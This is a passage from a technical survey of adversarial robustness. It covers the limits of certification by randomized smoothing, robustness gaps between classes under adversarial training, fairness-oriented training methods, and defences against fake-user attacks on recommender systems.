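Nobody can compute the agreement of a neural network exactly, so the tester has to estimate it from random draws. Cohen and colleagues used 100 draws to guess the top class and 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. This left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The number of draws also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 draws give the same class, the lower limit on the agreement is about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 draws the cap is about 2.5σ, so a hundred times as many draws increase it by only about half.

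Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so one graphics processor would need about 42 hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set. Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer draws of random noise. With 100 draws, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained 12% of the time because no class had a clear enough lead. With 10,000 draws, the abstention rate fell to 1%. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by moving a picture close to the edge of its certified region, where the vote is almost tied.

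Accuracy also falls, because the network must recognise pictures under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures. The table shows the best noise level they tried for each radius on ImageNet.

| Guaranteed Euclidean radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
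| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Raising σ allows larger radii, but the added noise obscures more of the image. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

### Per-pixel budgets

The guarantee suits Euclidean budgets much better than the maximum-norm budgets of most image benchmarks. A change of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires 99.975% agreement. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 in each of 150,528 values has a length of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require σ of at least 1.6, even with perfect agreement over 100,000 draws. In the table above, accuracy without attack is already only 44% at σ = 1.

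Converting in the other direction gives equally weak guarantees. A certified radius of 0.5 on ImageNet protects against changes of only a third of one colour level to every value, and a radius of 3.0 protects against changes of about two levels.

Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block, as in the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, averaging each block halves the noise, so the classifier can use twice the σ and certify twice the radius. But with the same limit on the change to each pixel, a maximum-norm attacker can also make a perturbation twice as long in Euclidean distance.

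The limit comes partly from the method. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a tester knows only how often the network outputs each class, the largest region that Gaussian noise can certify is a Euclidean ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of different shapes. It also covers several negative results about smoothing. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes the broader objection in its title. Guarantees of this kind, like the usual budgets, don't cover changes such as rotation.

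### Recent certified results

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. One of its classifiers has 79% accuracy without attack and a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. The certified accuracies at 0.5 and 1.0 are 25 and 27 points higher than those of Cohen and colleagues. At a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy is zero, the kind of abrupt drop that the cap on the radius produces. The denoising step also adds computation to each draw.

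Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to vary the noise level σ between pictures, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes that σ stays the same when an attacker alters a picture, so choosing σ separately for each picture is not enough to keep the guarantee.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It measures the size of a change to an image by adding up the absolute changes in its colour values. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, against 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These radii are also small relative to the usual maximum-norm budget, which allows a change of 8/255 in every colour value, or a total of 96 by this measure.

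The calculation treats the network as linear near each picture, much as Han and colleagues' first shortcut does. Unless a proof limits the error of this approximation, the new figures are estimates of robustness, and an attacker may still find exceptions. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, holds for any network because it relies only on counted votes.

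## Vulnerable classes and users behind an average score

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with equal numbers of test pictures. Its robust accuracy is 60% on nine classes and 20% on the tenth, so the average is 56%. An attacker who wants any mistake on a picture of any class succeeds 44% of the time, but one who can choose the class picks the tenth and succeeds 80% of the time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is robust on average but vulnerable when it has to recognise people.

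### Class gaps on balanced data

Gaps of this size are normal in adversarially trained networks, even when every class has the same number of training images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*To be Robust or to be Fair*, 2020) trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with PGD adversarial training. The table shows the two classes with the highest errors under standard training and the two with the lowest.

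| Class | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy across all ten classes averaged 84.5% on clean pictures and 43.6% under PGD. The standard network had no accuracy gap between classes under this attack only because it scored 0% in every class.

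Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats and 4.3 points on cars, and cats gained much less robustness. However, the clean error rate roughly tripled for both classes, from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Part of the gap in accuracy loss could therefore be an existing difference between the classes that grew as the network became less accurate overall.

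Benz and colleagues also found differences between classes under standard training and larger ones under adversarial training. They listed how far each class was above or below a network's average, then compared the lists of different networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was above 0.93 for every pair of network designs, and above 0.97 when the optimiser or learning-rate schedule changed. It was above 0.92 among five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, so on photographs the data mostly determine which classes are weak. On handwritten digits, two designs had a similarity of only 0.64.

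*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern across training methods. The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 for plain adversarial training, TRADES and two later methods, MART and HE.

| Class | Plain | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
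| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Average | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Methods with a higher average score do not always do better on the weak classes. TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 4.2 points on average and by 9 points on automobiles, but it is slightly worse on birds. HE has a higher average than MART but a lower worst-class robust accuracy.

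The measured gap also depends on the attack. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the network's output scores before computing the gradient. Against HE, the modified attack lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 17.6% on cats and from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer, but by only 3.6 points on horses. Evaluating with a weak attack can therefore overstate robustness most for the least robust classes.

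Some classes were less robust than others on all six datasets tested. The gap between the most and least robust classes was about 6 percentage points on handwritten digits, where average robust accuracy was above 95%, and 40 to 50 points on the CIFAR datasets and two others. It reached 80 points on ImageNet, though some of that gap is due to chance because ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class.

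### Distance to the boundary

Class gaps also exist in standard networks, but a test at 8/255 cannot detect them if every picture fails. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, instead measured how far pictures lie from the decision boundary. For a group $P$ of pictures and a distance $\tau$, they compute

$$\hat I_P(\tau) = \text{share of } P \text{ that is correctly labelled and more than } \tau \text{ from the boundary}.$$

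At $\tau = 0$ this measure is the group's clean accuracy, and at $\tau = \varepsilon$ it is the group's robust accuracy for that budget. Two groups can have the same clean accuracy but lose accuracy at different rates as $\tau$ grows. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier labels every point correctly, but a small perturbation budget can fool it on 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A different decision boundary for the same points is just as accurate and leaves 30% of each group vulnerable.

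Nanda and colleagues call such a difference robustness bias. They looked for it in ordinary networks, including on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The task was to predict a person's age group, which they consider flawed. Faces labelled "black" tended to be closer to the boundary in all the networks they tested, and faces labelled "asian" farther from it. For some age groups, the direction of the difference varied between networks, so the cause is partly the data and partly the boundary each network learns.

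Nanda and colleagues used two attacks to estimate upper bounds on these distances and randomized smoothing to estimate lower bounds. They checked the estimates on a linear model, for which exact distances are available, by comparing whether each of 151 groups was more or less robust than the rest of the data. Both attacks agreed with the exact answer for 125 groups. Smoothing agreed for 101, and guessing would agree for about 75. The attack results are the better evidence because they agreed more often.

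### Why robust training widens the gap

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether the wider gap simply follows from lower average accuracy. They studied a problem with two classes whose features have the same distance between means but different spreads:

$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{for the hard class,}\\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\, \sigma^2 I) & \text{for the easy class,}\end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta,\dots,\eta),\; K > 1.$$

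They proved that, for any maximum-norm budget between 0 and $\eta$, the best robust linear classifier has a lower clean error than the best standard one on the easy class and a higher clean error on the hard class.

A version with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The boundary with the highest clean accuracy is at −0.34. If an attacker can move each input by 1, the most accurate boundary is at 0.24, closer to the hard class.

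| Boundary | Easy class, clean | Hard class, clean | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| 0.24 | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% |

The attack pushes both classes one unit towards each other. The easy class is tightly packed, so many of its examples end up close to the old boundary. Moving the boundary away from them gains more correct classifications in the easy class than it loses in the hard class, whose examples are more spread out. Average accuracy under attack rises by 2.3 percentage points, but two classes that were equally robust end up 24 percentage points apart. Average clean accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points, so this drop explains little of the new gap.

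In this model, the easy class gains clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 cars and ships both lost some. The boundary shift can therefore explain only part of what happens in real networks, which also have more than two classes and curved boundaries.

A second proposed cause is that some classes closely resemble others. Benz and colleagues suggested that cats and dogs are less robust because they share more features with each other than with other classes. Tian and colleagues found that errors under attack mostly stay within broad groups. On STL-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, attacks often caused one animal to be misclassified as another, but almost never a dog as a truck. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, plotted the internal signals of a standard network and found cats near dogs, birds and deer, and far from cars and trucks. In their adversarially trained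 ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats. The two explanations are compatible, because a class that resembles several others is also a hard one. Background may matter too, since Tian and colleagues made the weakest class more robust by changing the background of its pictures.

### Scores by class for 22 networks

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared classes without running any attacks. They scored 22 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, most of them from 2019 to 2021. A correctly labelled picture gets the score

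$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\Big(p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j\Big),$$

where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. A mislabelled picture gets 0. If the network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the score of a cat picture is 0.50. The score of a class is the average over its pictures.

It is safer to treat $g(x)$ as a measure of how confidently a robust network separates the classes than as a certified lower bound on the Euclidean change needed to fool the network, which is what Shah and colleagues call it. The bound cannot hold for every network. A standard network that gives the correct class 0.95 and another class 0.05 would have a bound of about 1.13, but in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, changes of at most 0.5 reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0%. The score also changes with a temperature setting that rescales the network's outputs without moving its decision boundary.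 On CIFAR-10, ranking the networks by this score had a correlation of 0.66 with ranking them by robust accuracy, or 0.87 after Shah and colleagues tuned the temperature.

The class pattern is the same as in the attack results. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dog was the weakest in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally, because the difference between the best and worst class tends to grow with the average score. But their other figures suggest the opposite. The five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest average scores also have the five highest worst-class scores and the five lowest Gini coefficients. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality relative to the average, and is 0 when all classes are equal. In one of the strongest networks, automobile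 scores 0.616 and cat 0.283, a ratio of about two. In a weak one, truck scores 0.231 and cat 0.031, a ratio of more than seven. The stronger network has the larger absolute gap, but the weaker one is still easier to attack.

### Training for the worst class

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss, so it can accept a large loss in one class for small gains in several others. The simplest remedy is to give each class $k$ a weight $w_k$ and minimise

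$$\sum_k w_k R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked pictures of that class. Some methods go further and minimise only the largest $R_k$. They usually raise the weight of a class step by step as long as its loss stays high.

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning, starts from a robust network. In each round, it measures every class's natural error and boundary error, the two parts of robust error in TRADES, on held-out images. If either is more than 5 points above the average, the next round gives that error a larger weight. In a second version, a class with a high boundary error instead gets a larger perturbation budget during training, up to 16/255. A third version does both. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

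| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under PGD, average | Under PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Class weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Class-specific budgets | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Weights and budgets | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Class weights raised worst-class accuracy under attack by 9.4 points and lowered the average by 1.2. Class-specific budgets raised the worst class by 7.2 points and the average by 4.5. Combining the two methods raised the worst class by 13.2 points and the average by 3.7, but lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

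The average improved partly because the baseline was weak. Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD using a small network with early stopping, and TRADES has a higher average than any of the three versions. Compared with TRADES, the combined version gains 8.1 points on the worst class but loses 3.4 points on average, which is probably a fairer estimate of the trade-off. On SVHN, the combined version beat plain adversarial training on every measure and improved worst-class accuracy under attack by 9.7 points.

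Weights alone help less with robustness because they can reduce one kind of error in a class while increasing the other. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, more of the correctly labelled deer images withstood attacks, but the network mislabelled more unaltered ones. A larger budget for deer improved their robustness without this side effect.

The method of Zhi and colleagues, called CODAT or CODA, chooses the weights by a worst-case calculation. It considers every set of class weights within a certain distance of equal weights and trains against the most harmful one. The distance is a chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes in the weights after dividing each by the original weight. If the limit on this sum is $\rho$ and no weight has to become negative, the highest weighted loss is

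$$\bar R + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(R_k)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean loss over the classes and $\mathrm{Var}(R_k)$ its variance between classes. Training on this expression penalises differences between classes directly, so the trainer does not need a separate procedure to update the weights. Take the classifier from the start of this section, with error rates in place of losses: 0.4 in nine classes and 0.8 in the tenth. The mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.12. With $\rho = 0.25$, the weight of the tenth class rises from 10% to 25%, and the weighted error is 0.50. Zhi and colleagues report that CODAT makes robust accuracy more even across classes than earlier methods do. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) uses a different measure of distance between sets of weights and reports that two epochs of fine-tuning can make a robust network much fairer with little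 loss of average accuracy.

Any method that uses training data to identify weak classes may pick the wrong ones. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on training images is not always the lowest on test images. Two reweighting methods made this mismatch worse.

Their alternative uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often attacked pictures of one class receive the label of another. With the correct answers set to zero, each column adds up to the error rate of one class. The method penalises the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Lowering this norm limits the worst-class error, which with ten classes cannot exceed about 3.2 times the norm. The penalty is strongest when one class's errors all go to a single other class. If attacks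 cause 80% of cat pictures to be labelled as dogs, the norm is at least 0.8, but if the same errors are spread evenly over nine classes, the cat column only requires the norm to be at least 0.27. Jin and colleagues proved that worst-class error on new data is at most a multiple of the norm on the training data plus a term that depends on the network and the size of the training set. They report higher worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet.

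### Which users an attack reaches

In a recommender, an item that an attacker promotes may reach only some users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied which users are affected by fake-user attacks, counting a user as affected if any of the attacker's target items appeared in that user's top 50 recommendations.

In one experiment, two recommenders, matrix factorization and LightGCN, were trained for 300 epochs on poisoned Gowalla data, and every 30 epochs each user was classed as affected or unaffected by the attack. Most users were unaffected at all ten checks, and almost nobody was affected at all ten. Most of those affected at some point changed status several times. Some of these changes probably come from the cut-off, since a target item that drifts between 49th and 52nd place changes a user's status each time it crosses the cut-off, without much changing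 what the user sees.

In LightGCN, users whom the model fitted better, as measured by lower training loss, tended to be affected more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more closely a model fits a user, the more easily it picks up the user's indirect link to the target item through items that both the user and fake accounts have chosen. In one example, the cosine similarity to the target item was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

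This is a correlation, and users' tastes could explain some of it. Users who like popular items may be easy for the model to fit, and they also have the most in common with fake accounts that choose popular items.

### A separate perturbation for each user

Zhang and colleagues argue that using one perturbation size for all users protects some too little or harms others. They illustrate this with adversarial personalized ranking (APR), which uses the same size for everyone. At a size of 0.2, a vulnerable user still saw the target item. At 0.7, the attack on that user failed, but recommendations became worse for another user whom the attack had not reached. These two examples don't show how common such harm is, but APR raised average recommendation quality in all 14 of the study's settings, so any harm was too small or too rare to lower the average.

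Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT) follows APR but recalculates each user's perturbation during training. Users with a low training loss should get a larger perturbation because they are more likely to be vulnerable. The larger perturbation may also reduce overfitting for well-fitted users whom no attack affects.

The paper's equation for the size does not match this description. It gives user $u$ a perturbation of

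$$\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{L_u - \bar L}{\bar L}\Big)^{-1}\right),$$

where $L_u$ is the user's loss, $\bar L$ is the average loss, $\rho$ sets the overall scale and $\sigma$ is the function in the BPR loss. By this equation, a user with half the average loss gets $0.12\rho$ and one with twice the average loss gets $0.73\rho$, so the well-fitted user gets less. The equation probably contains a misprint. With $(\bar L - L_u)/\bar L$ inside $\sigma$, the two users would get $0.62\rho$ and $0.27\rho$, in line with the description.

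Across 22 combinations of dataset, model and attack, VAT reduced attack success by an average of 21.53% relative to the best alternative in each. Another defence did better than VAT in two of these combinations, which the average counts as zero change. Counting them as losses would lower the average to about 18%. With matrix factorization, attack success was lower under PamaCF than under VAT in ten of 11 settings and the same in the other.

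VAT also improved recommendations by an average of 12.36% over matrix factorization with no defence, but by between 0.2% and 4.4% over the best other defence. Most of the 12.36% therefore comes from adversarial training in general, as with PamaCF.

Zhang and colleagues also tested one attack that they had adapted to the defence. It brought each target item to 0.033% of users, compared with 0.028% for the original attack. Against the best other defence, the adapted attack reached 0.049%. The small increase from adapting the attack is encouraging, but they could not adapt the stronger Rev attack in the same way.

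### Attacks on one group

Attackers can also target one group of users, as Xie and colleagues did in a test on the women in the MovieLens-1M data. If a group makes up 5% of all users and an attack reaches 20% of that group and nobody else, it reaches only 1% of all users, so a defence based on the overall share may treat it as minor. A system can also be equally accurate for two groups and still protect one of them much less. In classification, Nanda and colleagues warn that some groups may be easier to attack because their inputs lie closer to the decision boundary.

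### What to report beyond the mean

For a classifier with few classes, the most useful figure to report alongside the average is the robust accuracy of the worst class, with that class's name and number of test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a measured accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 50 per class, the standard error would be 5.7 points.

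When there are many classes, the lowest accuracy measured for any class is misleadingly low. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a true robust accuracy of 60%, the lowest measured value would still be around 38% by chance. A low quantile, such as the accuracy that 90% of classes reach or exceed, is more stable. Evaluators can also identify the weakest classes on one set of images and measure their accuracy on another.

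The gap between the best and worst class is a poor substitute for these figures because it can be small when every class is weak. A standard network at 8/255 scores 0% in every class, so it has no gap. Combining the average and the gap in a single number does not solve this. One of Shah and colleagues' measures subtracts half the gap from the average. All five of their ImageNet networks score below zero on it, so a network with 0% in every class would rank above them. Results at several budgets are more informative, since two classes may be equally robust at 2/255 and far apart at 8/255.

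A report on a recommender should give the share of users who see a target item in a list of the length the platform displays. The VAT study's attack figures are averages over five target items. In the worst undefended case, a target reached 1.8% of users on average, so the share who saw at least one target was between 1.8% and 8.8%. Breaking this share down by activity, taste and demographic group would show whether the attack concentrates on certain people. Measuring recommendation quality for the worst-served tenth of users would show whether a defence harms people whom the attack never reached. Because the affected users change during training, a single check undercounts them. If 1% are affected at each of ten checks, the share affected at least once could be from 1% to 10%.
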